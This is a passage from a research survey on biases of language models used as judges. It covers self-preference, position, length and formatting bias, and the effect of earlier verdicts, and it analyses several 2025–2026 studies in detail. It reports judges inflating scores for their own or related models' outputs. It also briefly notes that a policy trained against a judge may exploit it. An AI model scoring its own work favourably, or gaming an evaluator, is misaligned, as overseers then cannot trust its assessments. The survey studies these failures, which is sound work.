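Wataoka and colleagues used 33,000 conversations in which people compared answers by two models. They sorted the pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, and checked how often the judge and the human voters preferred each answer. Four of the six open models in the main test favoured the less surprising answer more strongly than people did. In a further test, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also responded to perplexity more than people did.

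The key test compared pairs that included the judge's own answer with pairs that did not. The same four models preferred probable text about equally strongly in both groups. A judge like this can favour its own answer without recognising it, because it would favour any text it finds equally probable, whoever wrote it.

GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference of the eight models that Wataoka and colleagues measured. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the rival's. The difference, 0.52, is their measure of bias. They could not test whether perplexity explains this bias in GPT-4 because they could not obtain the model's perplexities.

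This measure may overstate the bias of strong judges. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 comparisons. If they had voted wrongly in 5% of the cases where GPT-4's answer was really better, those votes would account for about 100 of its 278 losses. An unbiased judge would then seem to favour GPT-4 in those cases.

The study does not test a real series of model sizes. Its closest comparison is between two versions of Vicuna, where the 13B version showed marked self-preference and the 7B version showed little. Any effect of size therefore has to be inferred from the mechanism, which could make smaller judges favour their own answers either more or less.

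A larger model is better at predicting other models' text, which could narrow the gap in perplexity between its own answers and theirs. It may also be better at judging content, so familiarity would influence its verdict less. Both effects would reduce self-preference. But a larger model may also be more confident in what it writes even when it is wrong, and would then assign especially high probability to its own mistakes. This would fit the high harmful rates of the larger Qwen2.5 judges, but Chen, Wei and colleagues did not measure perplexity.

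The prediction is clearer for small models that learned from a larger teacher, as the small Qwen3 models did. If judges favour text that is more probable to them, these models should favour their teacher's answers as well as their own, because training made the teacher's text more probable. Counting only how often such a judge picks its own answers would then miss part of the bias.

### Comparing answers of equal quality

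In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove differences in answer quality before judging instead of correcting for them afterwards. They had 20 models, from 3B to 671B parameters, answer 100 open-ended questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points. Human experts agreed with this sorting about 80% of the time on a set of deliberately close cases.

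Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, judging each pair in both orders. Its bias is the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline, which is how often it chose one particular answer of the two both times when both came from other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a 560B model, had the strongest bias towards its own answers, at 0.31 (74% minus a baseline of 43%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers, at −0.23.

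Yang and colleagues write in their introduction that stronger models often have a larger bias, but they found no clear correlation between the quality of a model's answers and its bias. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral. Of the 13 models that could reliably recognise a much better answer, six favoured themselves, four favoured others and three showed little bias.

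In the two families that allow a comparison of sizes, the larger judges favoured their own answers less. Bias fell from 0.181 at 12B to 0.152 at 27B in Gemma 3, and from −0.001 at 3B to −0.060 at 8B and −0.151 at 70B in Llama 3. However, the Llama models come from different releases, and the larger ones were further from neutral. The 3B model had almost no bias but wasn't a fair judge, since it picked the better answer in only 51 of 100 cases when one answer was much better than the other.

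Across families, however, larger models had a positive bias more often. Six of the seven models listed with more than 100B parameters had one, compared with only the two Gemma models among the nine smaller models with listed sizes. But all seven large models are mixtures of experts that use between 12B and 37B parameters for each token, fewer than the 70B Llama model uses, so they are not especially large if the number of active parameters is what matters. Training also seems to matter more than size here. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3, both with 671B parameters, had biases of 0.024 and 0.226, a wider gap than the one between the 3B and 70B Llama models.

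Yang and colleagues intended their baseline to remove general preferences for length or style, but it can't do this fully. When a judge consistently prefers one of two answers by other models, it consistently rejects the other. Over all such pairs, the baseline is therefore half the share of consistent verdicts, whatever length or style the judge prefers. A judge that prefers long answers and writes them would still seem to favour itself, so the measure can't separate self-preference from length bias.

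The researchers had four judges, including both Gemma models, compare the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on more criteria won overall. This lowered the judges' bias by an average of 31.5%. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning before giving a single overall verdict reduced the bias less, and sometimes slightly increased it. This again suggests that reasoning helps less on open-ended questions than on maths or code.

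### Telling a judge whose answer it is reading

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in wording by giving ten models the same list of 200 one-sentence story elements, such as events and characters. They asked each model 30 times to pick the 20 most useful for a story. The models' selections differed enough that a simple classifier could tell which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

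The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one. Seven gave their own selections a higher average score, but this was mostly because some models made better selections and some judges gave higher scores overall. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for both, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. That figure excludes two judges that gave nearly every selection one of two adjacent scores. A separate analysis of all ten judges also found no significant self-preference.

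Chae and colleagues see this as evidence against the probability mechanism, because a model's own selections should be familiar to it. The test is limited because every selection consisted of sentences from the same list in random order, so much of what makes one model's text more probable than another's was missing.

In a second experiment, the prompt labelled selections as either the judge's own or another language model's, and half of these labels were false. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, by an average of 0.43 points, while the actual source of the selection had no detectable effect. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered feasibility scores.

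The experiment was not designed to test size. Its closest comparison is between a 35B model from the Qwen3.6 family, where the "own" label added 0.65 points, and its commercial counterpart, Qwen3.6-Plus, where it added 0.62. Labels that give real names may work differently. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Koo and colleagues in which showing the models' names made larger judges favour themselves less and smaller judges favour themselves more. A developer who compares judges of different sizes therefore needs to hide the names of the models that wrote the answers from every judge, because the names alone could change which size looks more biased.

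## Position, length and other surface biases across judge sizes and training methods

An answer's position in the prompt, length, formatting or confident tone can sway a judge even when the judge wrote neither answer. Early evidence suggested that more capable judges resist these surface features. In the padded-list test that Zheng and colleagues ran in 2023, GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. When the two answers swapped places, GPT-4 kept the same verdict in 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude in 24%. The developers never published the sizes of these three models, so these results could not show whether parameter count caused the differences.

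### Adding one misleading cue at a time

Experimenters measure surface bias by changing something that shouldn't matter and checking whether the judge's verdict changes. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for 12 kinds of bias in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* and called the resulting test JudgeBiasBench. For each bias, they sampled 500 pairs of answers in which people had already marked the better one.

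For seven of the biases, a Gemini model rewrote both answers, adding a misleading feature to the worse one and removing it from the better one. The features were extra length, citations, attractive formatting, confident wording, agreement with the user, emotional tone and specific-sounding detail. For example, the better answer might say that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, while the worse one claims the opposite and cites an invented book.

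The other five tests kept the original wording of both answers. In three of them, the prompt either claimed that 90% of people prefer the worse answer, showed the worse answer first, or placed "wait, let me think about it" between the two answers so that the second looked like a correction of the first. For gender and race, Zhou and colleagues added a sentence such as "I am a woman" to the start of the better answer. A judge might mark this answer down because the sentence is irrelevant, so these two tests don't isolate prejudice.

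Zhou and colleagues then used a stronger Gemini model to check the pairs with altered answers, and kept only those where its choice still matched the original human preference. This left 4,504 pairs across the 12 tests. Two PhD students checked 100 of the rewritten pairs and found that 95 contained the intended cue and 97 kept the original order of quality.

The main measure is the bias sensitivity rate (BSR):

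BSR = (pairs judged correctly before the cue and wrongly after it) / (pairs judged correctly before the cue)

If a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right and the cue makes it get 20 of those 80 wrong, its BSR is 25%. BSR excludes pairs the judge got wrong before the cue was added, so ordinary mistakes aren't counted as bias.

### Judges of the same size can differ fourfold

Among the judges that Zhou and colleagues used as released, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest BSR, at 10.2%, followed by DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Kimi K2, at about 12%. Two much smaller general-purpose models, Qwen3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse, at 22.2% and 26.9% respectively.

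This looks like an effect of size, but other judges with 7B or 8B parameters ranged from 11.4% to 42.4%. The highest rate belonged to Prometheus 7B, a generative judge that its developers had trained specifically for grading. The lowest belonged to two 8B scalar reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose developers had used a large, carefully filtered set of preferences. (Scalar reward models score each answer separately, so their figures cover only nine of the 12 biases.)

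These differences didn't show up in accuracy on the original pairs. One of the Skywork models and another scalar reward model, both built on Llama 3.1 8B, each judged 83% of those pairs correctly. The cues overturned 11.4% of the Skywork model's correct verdicts and 23.3% of the other model's.

### Training judges to ignore the cues

Zhou and colleagues also trained their own judges with a method they call bias-aware training. They rewrote rejected answers to include a misleading cue and discarded any rewrite that had become better than the preferred answer. In one example, a user asks for "2 plus 2 but spooky", and the rewritten answer says the result is "undoubtedly" 666. This rewrite sounds confident but is still wrong, so it stays in the training set.

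The researchers trained generative judges on these pairs with reinforcement learning. They trained scalar reward models with contrastive learning, which trains the model to score the preferred answer above both the original rejected answer and the version with the cue. The table compares 7B Qwen2.5 judges trained with and without the added cues. The generative judge's training data had one pair with a cue for every four ordinary pairs.

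| 7B judge | Accuracy before the cue | Accuracy after the cue | BSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, ordinary training | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| Generative, bias-aware training | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| Scalar, ordinary training | 74.3% | 58.4% | 30.4% |
| Scalar, bias-aware training | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% |

Bias-aware training cut the BSR by about half for the generative judge and by more for the scalar one. But both judges were then more accurate with the misleading cue than without it. A judge that ignored the cue should be about equally accurate in both cases. These judges may have learned that a citation or a confident tone marks the worse answer, because in the added training examples it always did. If so, they could penalise good answers that cite real sources. The BSR doesn't capture this, because it counts only verdicts that change from right to wrong.

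The training also lowered scores on other tests. On JudgeBench, a set of hard pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, the generative judge's score fell from 53.4% to 49.7% and the scalar judge's from 62.3% to 58.3%. On RewardBench, an easier and more general test, the generative judge's score fell from 80.4% to 75.2% when half of its training pairs contained cues, and to 79.7% when one in five did.

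### Qwen2.5 judges from 0.5B to 14B

Zhou and colleagues applied the same training to Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B. Accuracy rose with size for both generative judges and scalar reward models, with and without the cues. The BSR fell noticeably with size for generative judges, but it stayed low for scalar reward models at every size, with only slight fluctuations.

For scalar reward models, training therefore did much more than size to reduce the effect of surface cues. A small model with bias-aware training was about as resistant to the cues as a large one, although it was less accurate overall. Zhou and colleagues suggest that learning from differences between scores makes these models focus on relative quality. The cues may also be easy to recognise, so that even a 0.5B model can learn to discount them.

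For generative judges, both training and size helped, but the experiment can't determine which helped more. Every judge in the size series had bias-aware training, so the series doesn't show how much size helps without such training. Among the released judges, the large ones had lower rates than Qwen3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which hints at an effect of size, but these judges also differ in family and training.

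### Why fewer flipped verdicts may not mean less bias

A judge can have a lower BSR simply because it is more accurate. Suppose a judge has no bias but can identify the better answer in only 40 of 100 pairs and picks at random in the other 60. It gets about 70 right, 30 of them by chance. If any change to the text makes it pick at random again in those 60 pairs, about 15 of the 30 lucky verdicts will become wrong, and its BSR will be 15/70, or 21%.

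A second unbiased judge knows the better answer in 80 pairs and guesses in 20. It gets 90 right, 10 of them by luck, and about five of those turn wrong, so its BSR is only 5.6%. In general, an unbiased judge of this kind with accuracy a has

BSR = (1 − a) / 2a.

Leaving out the pairs a judge got wrong at the start doesn't solve this problem, because the lucky guesses remain.

Counting flips in both directions is one way to tell whether a judge is guessing or following a cue that favours the worse answer. Guessing turns some right verdicts wrong and some wrong ones right, while such a cue mainly turns right verdicts wrong. The published counts allow this comparison. The last column shows right-to-wrong flips minus wrong-to-right flips as a share of all pairs, which equals the judge's loss of accuracy.

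| Judge | BSR | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.2% | 384 | 291 | 2.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 12.4% | 437 | 340 | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.8% | 444 | 222 | 4.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.2% | 766 | 303 | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.9% | 886 | 416 | 10.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 | 21.5% |

Most of Claude's flips cancelled out, so its BSR of 10.2% overstates how much the cues misled it. But the gap between the large models and the two small Qwen judges remains, so accuracy doesn't fully explain it. The Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B lost only 1.5% on its nine tests, which could be due to chance, so it again shows that a small judge can resist these cues. However, the net loss can understate bias, because a judge's preference for long answers would partly cancel its distrust of citations.

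In the Qwen2.5 series, generative judges became more accurate as their BSR fell, so some of the fall may come from fewer lucky guesses. But accuracy can't be the only influence on BSR, because the scalar reward models also became more accurate with size and their BSR barely changed.

### Position bias within a provider's range

Results from more recent judges can show whether surface bias still falls with size. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges released between April 2024 and March 2026. They turned off or limited the judges' reasoning where they could.

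Their measure of position bias is |P(A) − 0.5|, where P(A) is how often the judge picks the answer shown first across both orders of every pair. A fair judge scores 0, and one that always picks the first answer scores 0.5. They also report the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the verdict changes after a swap. The table compares larger and smaller models from the same providers. Position bias is measured on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions from Zheng and colleagues. Accuracy is Cohen's kappa on JudgeBench, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. A dash means that Norman and colleagues did not measure the flip rate.

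| Judge | Position bias | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Kappa, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.875 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.015 | 4.1% | 8.5% | 0.782 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 12.3% | 16.4% | 0.653 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | – | – | 0.603 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.578 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.606 |
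| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 13.7% | 19.6% | 0.372 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.053 | 7.8% | 18.1% | 0.487 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.050 | – | – | 0.466 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | – | – | 0.309 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.325 |

A provider's higher-tier models are mostly more accurate than its lower-tier ones, except that GPT-4o is not more accurate than GPT-4o-mini. Position bias follows tier less reliably. It falls from Haiku to Opus and from Flash to Pro, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 show no less of it than their mini versions, and GPT-5.4 shows more. Even Gemini Flash and Pro differed in more than size in the test, because Norman and colleagues turned off Flash's reasoning but left Pro a small budget of 128 tokens.

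GPT-5.4-mini has less position bias than GPT-5.4 but changes its verdict more often when the answers are swapped. This can happen because position bias measures only the net preference for one position. If a judge picks the first answer in both orders for 10 of 100 pairs, and the second answer in both orders for another 10, its flip rate is 20% but its position bias is zero.

Qwen3 8B, an open model, had the highest position bias of all 21 judges, at 0.192. Among the larger open models, Llama 3.3 70B had 0.057, gpt-oss-120b had 0.037, and the much larger DeepSeek V3.2 had 0.094. Qwen3 8B was also the most repeatable judge, giving almost exactly the same verdicts when Norman and colleagues ran it again on the same prompts. Repeating a test can't reveal position bias, because a judge that always prefers the same position will make the same errors each time.

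Apparent bias also depends on difficulty. The median flip rate rose from about 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B, the second-least accurate of the 21 judges on JudgeBench, it rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, while it fell for Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate. The researchers only swapped the answers in both tests, so the increase probably comes from judges relying more on position, or on chance, when they can't tell which answer is better.

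### Length bias changes direction between families

Norman and colleagues measured length bias as the correlation between the judge's verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. On MT-Bench, this correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that length bias has become much less of a practical concern, though they used only one prompt and one measure of length bias.

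These correlations can't show whether length bias falls with size. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02, so the differences between judges are too small to interpret. The measure also doesn't separate length from quality. If the longer answers were worse on average, a judge biased toward length could still show a correlation near zero.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found much larger effects in a more controlled test. It used 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, nearly three times as long but no better, so an unbiased judge should declare a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter.

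Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, so the larger Gemini model favoured length more. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter answers, at −0.12, but this preference is uncertain because the score represents a net difference of only six verdicts across 50 pairs. In a separate test on 25 pairs where the shorter answer was cut off, every judge preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so the judges could tell useful length from padding when the difference was obvious.

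Formatting had a stronger effect than length for four of the five judges. Soumik paired plain prose with the same content in Markdown, which added headings, bold type and lists. On the same scale, the preference for Markdown was 0.76 for Gemini Pro, 0.72 for Gemini Flash, 0.68 for Claude, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who read 30 of the pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. The difference between the two Gemini models is negligible, so using a larger model from the same provider did not reduce the bias here either.

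Soumik found position bias of at most 0.04 for all five judges, including Gemini Flash, which had one of the highest rates in the tests by Norman and colleagues. Bias was probably this low because Soumik tested position with identical answers. A judge can easily see that two identical answers deserve a tie, but position can more easily influence a close decision between answers that differ.

Soumik also tried to reduce bias by changing the prompts. The most successful method asked the judge to score five criteria and reason step by step, then repeated this with the answers swapped and declared a tie if the verdicts differed. With this method, Gemini Flash agreed with human labels in 71.0% of 400 comparisons, a gain of 7.5 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 69.5%, a gain of 11.5. Both gains were larger than the difference between the two models. The models' final results are too close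 to rank, but each Gemini verdict cost about a fifteenth as much.

### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

Developers sometimes send many items to a judge in one conversation to save tokens, so the judge sees its earlier verdicts each time it gives a new one. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether earlier verdicts affect later ones by asking 12 models yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals. Each question came either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts, which were mostly yes, mostly no or evenly split.

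The effect was small on average, at about five percentage points. Temkit compares models by Cohen's d, the average shift divided by its standard deviation. Cohen's d was 0.17 overall. Five earlier verdicts had about as much effect as 50.

Among Anthropic's models, the effect fell from 0.22 for Haiku 4.5 to 0.18 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.17 for Opus 4.6, but these differences are within the margin of error. The clearest decline was between two OpenAI models, from 0.34 for GPT-4.1 Nano to 0.17 for GPT-5.2, though they belong to different generations. Among Google's models, the effect rose from 0.18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.27 for the larger Pro. Temkit calls this result tentative because usage limits cut the Gemini tests short. Pro also had to reason for up to 256 tokens, while Flash answered immediately.

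The effect varied widely among small open models. It was 0.32 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.08 for Qwen3.5 4B, though the latter was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Qwen3 4B shifted by 0.19 in the opposite direction to most other models.

The meaning of those directions is less clear. The paper describes most models as following their earlier verdicts, but by its own formula, a history of mostly "no" made another "no" less likely. In a follow-up that measured word probabilities in GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, both kinds of history made "yes" more likely. So the evidence that earlier verdicts change later ones is stronger than the evidence that judges imitate them.

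Here too, the effect was larger when a model was uncertain. It was 0.36 on the items where the model's answers varied most in fresh conversations, compared with 0.15 where it always gave the same answer. A larger model that is unsure about fewer items would therefore show a smaller average effect, even if it was just as easy to sway when unsure. Temkit recommends starting a new conversation for each item, which avoids the problem for judges of any size.

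### Reasoning in judges from 0.6B to 4B

A developer who can't afford a larger judge could let a small one reason before its verdict. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested this on RewardBench with three sizes of Qwen3, a model that can answer with or without written reasoning, so each size could be compared with itself. Every judge evaluated each pair in both orders, and guessing would give 50%. The table shows accuracy on the benchmark's four parts and their average. The last column shows the judge's computation relative to the same model without reasoning.

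| Qwen3 judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Maths and code reasoning | Average | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, no reasoning | 64.0% | 44.5% | 47.8% | 51.5% | 52.0% | 1× |
| 0.6B, reasoning | 83.0% | 46.6% | 48.1% | 70.3% | 62.0% | 2.2× |
| 1.7B, no reasoning | 86.5% | 46.6% | 71.6% | 65.8% | 67.6% | 1× |
| 1.7B, reasoning | 93.0% | 60.1% | 71.7% | 86.9% | 77.9% | 1.8× |
| 4B, no reasoning | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 1× |
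| 4B, reasoning | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 89.7% | 1.8× |

Reasoning raised average accuracy by about 10 percentage points at every size. The 1.7B judge with reasoning came close to the 4B judge without it. If computation per token is proportional to parameter count, the smaller judge would also use about a quarter less computation, even though it generates more text. But even with reasoning, the 0.6B judge stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety, which is worse than random guessing.

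Other ways of helping the 4B judge were less efficient. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt raised average accuracy by 4.5 points but took about eight times the computation. Safety was an exception. Detailed marking criteria worked better there than reasoning, raising the 4B judge's accuracy to 95.3% and the 1.7B judge's to 84.5% with only about a quarter more computation. Jayarao and colleagues say this is because safety judgments depend on following a specific policy.

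The surface bias tests used only the 4B judge and measured how often its verdict stayed the same after a change that shouldn't matter. Reasoning raised its consistency from 83.4% to 91.3% when the answers were swapped, from 86.6% to 91.8% when the judge was told that most people preferred one answer, and from 73.9% to 83.5% when another model lengthened the worse answer. Length remained the hardest of the six tested biases to resist.

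Much of this improvement may come from better accuracy. On maths and code, reasoning raised accuracy from 77.1% to 96.1% and consistency after a swap from 76.4% to 96.4%. On ordinary chat, accuracy was already 95.1% without reasoning and barely changed with it, and consistency after a swap stayed at 95.3%. Jayarao and colleagues did not train any policies with these judges, and the results of Raychev and colleagues suggest that a judge that does well on a fixed test may still be exploitable once a policy is trained against it.

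## Self-preference in judges that see images

The measurements of self-preference so far come from judges that read only text. A judge that also sees images has another source of self-preference. If it mistakes a bow for a blowgun when it describes a picture, it may make the same mistake when it checks the description, and then mark the error as correct. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) measured self-preference in 12 multimodal large language models (MLLMs), ten open and two proprietary.

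### Twelve models score one another's captions

Each of the 12 models wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs, for a total of 54,000 captions. All 12 then scored every caption from 0 to 100, once with only the image and once with ten human-written captions as references, which produced 1,296,000 scores. The prompt told them to give reasons, then a score for how well the caption covered the important content of the image. It didn't name the model that wrote the caption.

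Wataoka and colleagues suggested that text-only judges favour text to which they assign high probability. Koyama and colleagues expected the same of multimodal judges but did not test this mechanism directly.

A judge's average score for its own captions mixes three things: how generous the judge is, how good the captions are, and how much the judge favours itself. To isolate the third, Koyama and colleagues put the average scores in a table with a row for each captioning model and a column for each judge. They then standardised the table twice, using

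z = (score − mean) / standard deviation.

The first pass works down each column and removes differences in how generous the judges are and how widely they spread their scores. The second works along each row and removes differences in caption quality. The diagonal cells, where a model judges its own captions, then hold the self-preference scores, which Koyama and colleagues call philautia scores, from the Greek for self-love.

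In this invented example, only judge C shows self-preference. Each cell shows the average score, then the value after the first pass, then the final value.

| Captions by | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 → 0 → **0.71** | 85 → 0 → 0.71 | 60 → −1.22 → −1.41 |
| Model B | 80 → 1.22 → 0.71 | 90 → 1.22 → **0.71** | 70 → 0 → −1.41 |
| Model C | 60 → −1.22 → −0.71 | 80 → −1.22 → −0.71 | 80 → 1.22 → **1.41** |

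Judge A's scores have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 8.16, so its 80 for model B becomes (80 − 70)/8.16 = 1.22. Judge B gives higher scores over a narrower range, but its values after the first pass are the same as judge A's because the two agree on the models' relative quality. The three values in the bottom row have a mean of −0.41 and a standard deviation of 1.15, so judge C's score for its own captions becomes (1.22 + 0.41)/1.15 = 1.41.

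### What the score cannot show

Judges A and B also have positive self-preference scores in the example, although neither favours itself. Judge C ranks its own captions first, which moves the other two models lower on its scale, so A and B seem to rate themselves highly by comparison. A positive score means only that, after the first pass, a judge rates its own captions higher than the judges do on average.

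The score also doesn't measure how many points a judge adds. Judge C gave its own captions 80, but would have given them 50 if it had agreed with the other judges. If it had given them 51, its self-preference score would still have been 1.41. Because the other two judges agree exactly, any extra points from judge C, however few, produce the maximum score.

That maximum depends on the number of judges. After the second pass, the values in a row of M judges sum to zero and their squares sum to M, so no value can exceed √(M − 1). The maximum is √2 (about 1.41) for three judges and √11 (about 3.32) for 12. A judge with a value near 3.32 disagrees with 11 others that largely agree among themselves.

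A judge's self-preference score can differ widely from the number of points it adds to its own captions. Semantic Machine Intelligence Lab's *To What Extent Does MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibit Cross-Model Preference Bias?* (2026), a later set of slides from the same group, gives the underlying averages for six of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own captions 96.9 on average, while GPT-4o gave Gemini's captions 81.3. Part of the gap arises because Gemini scored most other models higher than GPT-4o did. Gemini's captions were also good, and GPT-4o ranked them first of the six. After allowing for both, the averages imply that Gemini added roughly seven or eight points to its own captions and GPT-4o two or three to its own. Their self-preference scores within this group of six were much closer, at 1.72 for Gemini and 1.24 for GPT-4o.

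One judge's extreme score can also hide another judge's self-preference. When the judges had references, LLaVA-1.5 gave Qwen2.5-VL's captions a score of −3.25, the lowest in the table. The squared scores in that row add up to 12, and this one accounts for 10.6, so no other score in the row could exceed about 0.95. Qwen2.5-VL scored itself at 0.49, the lowest self-score of any model, but this rose to 0.93 when Koyama and colleagues left LLaVA-1.5 out of the calculation.

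### Every model scores above zero

All 12 self-preference scores were positive, with and without references. The table lists the models by parameter count. The paper's text gives no exact score for Phi-3.5-Vision with references.

| Judge | Parameters | With references | Without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 4.2B | – | 1.26 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.3B | 1.37 | 1.10 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 7.1B | 1.19 | 1.83 |
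| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 7.1B | 2.16 | 1.09 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 8.0B | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 8.1B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.3B | 0.49 | 1.12 |
| Eagle2-9B | 8.9B | 1.52 | 1.05 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 13.4B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 27.5B | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | not published | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not published | 2.64 | 1.84 |

Twelve positive scores don't prove that each model favours itself, because a few strongly biased judges could raise the other judges' scores, as in the invented example. Koyama and colleagues therefore also compared each judge's verdict on itself with its verdicts on all 12 models. With references, Gemma, Eagle2 and Gemini each scored themselves more than two standard deviations above their average verdict. GPT-4o was the only judge to score itself less than one standard deviation above its average, which is better evidence of low bias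 than Qwen2.5-VL's distorted 0.49. According to the Semantic Machine Intelligence Lab's slides, judges' preference for their own captions also remained statistically significant with other prompts and other sets of models.

With references, self-preference scores were lower for four models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, but much higher for Molmo, Gemini and two of the LLaVA models. The increases may be surprising, because references give the judge something to go by besides its own view of the image. These shifts are hard to interpret because each score depends on all 12 judges. If references make the other 11 agree more closely, a judge's score can rise even if it adds no more points to its own captions than before.

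A reference that gives the right answer may reduce self-preference more than ten loose descriptions of a photograph. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), three judges from different companies graded the same five models on visual reasoning tasks, using identical reference answers. After adjusting for how strict each judge was, the remaining preferences for models from a judge's own company were small, and two of the four were negative. However, with only five models and three judges, the study had little power to detect a modest bias.

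### When the judge repeats its own mistake

In one of Koyama and colleagues' examples, Gemini described a workshop full of wooden beehives with a beekeeper at work, but the wood was not beehives and the picture showed no beekeeper. Most judges scored the caption below their own averages, but Gemini gave it 100, about 24 points above its average. DeepSeek-VL2 gave 94 to its own caption that mistook a bow for a blowgun, and LLaVA-1.5 gave 93 to its own caption that mistook rice crispy balls for marshmallows.

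In these cases, the judge may be misreading the image the same way it did when it wrote the caption, rather than favouring its own style. A judge that mistakenly sees beehives in the picture will approve any caption that mentions them, whoever wrote it. The double standardisation can't separate the two explanations, because both make a model rate its own captions higher than other judges do. Replacing the caption with another model's caption containing the same mistake would test this, much as Roytburg and colleagues did with wrong answers in text.

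Self-preference rose with image complexity, which fits the idea of shared misreading. The Semantic Machine Intelligence Lab sorted the images by how similar their human captions were, assuming that people describe simple images alike and complex ones differently. Average self-preference was 0.95 on simple images, 1.20 on intermediate ones and 1.70 on complex ones. The slides suggest that a complex image offers many things to mention, and that a model attends to the same ones when it writes and when it judges. It may also hallucinate the same objects both times. The comparison used existing images, so something else about the complex ones could be responsible.

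### Preference within model families

The rest of the table shows which other models each judge favours. Four of the 12 models contain a Qwen language model: Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision. With references, nine of the 12 values these four gave one another were positive. This was the second-highest count among the 495 possible groups of four.

The slides suggest that the reason is a shared image encoder, the component that turns an image into numbers, or a shared language model. The language model is more plausible because the four models mostly use different encoders. But the exact cause remains unknown, and the result could also be chance. If positive and negative values were equally likely, at least nine of the 12 would be positive about one time in 14.

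LLaVA-1.5 also favoured its two successors, LLaVA-NeXT (1.40) and LLaVA-OneVision (1.30). LLaVA-NeXT reuses some of LLaVA-1.5's training data and the connector that passes image features to the language model. LLaVA-OneVision was trained partly on image descriptions written by a larger LLaVA-NeXT model. Koyama and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, strongly favoured each other. They couldn't trace the cause because OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's design or training data.

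*Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) found a similar pattern using human scores as the standard. Its GPT-4o judge scored GPT-5 an average of 0.85 points higher than people did, but scored open models accurately or too strictly. A Gemini 3 judge scored every model too high, by 0.36 to 1.08 points. A developer who avoids having a model grade itself may therefore still get biased results if the judge is an older or larger model from the same family.

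### Combining judges

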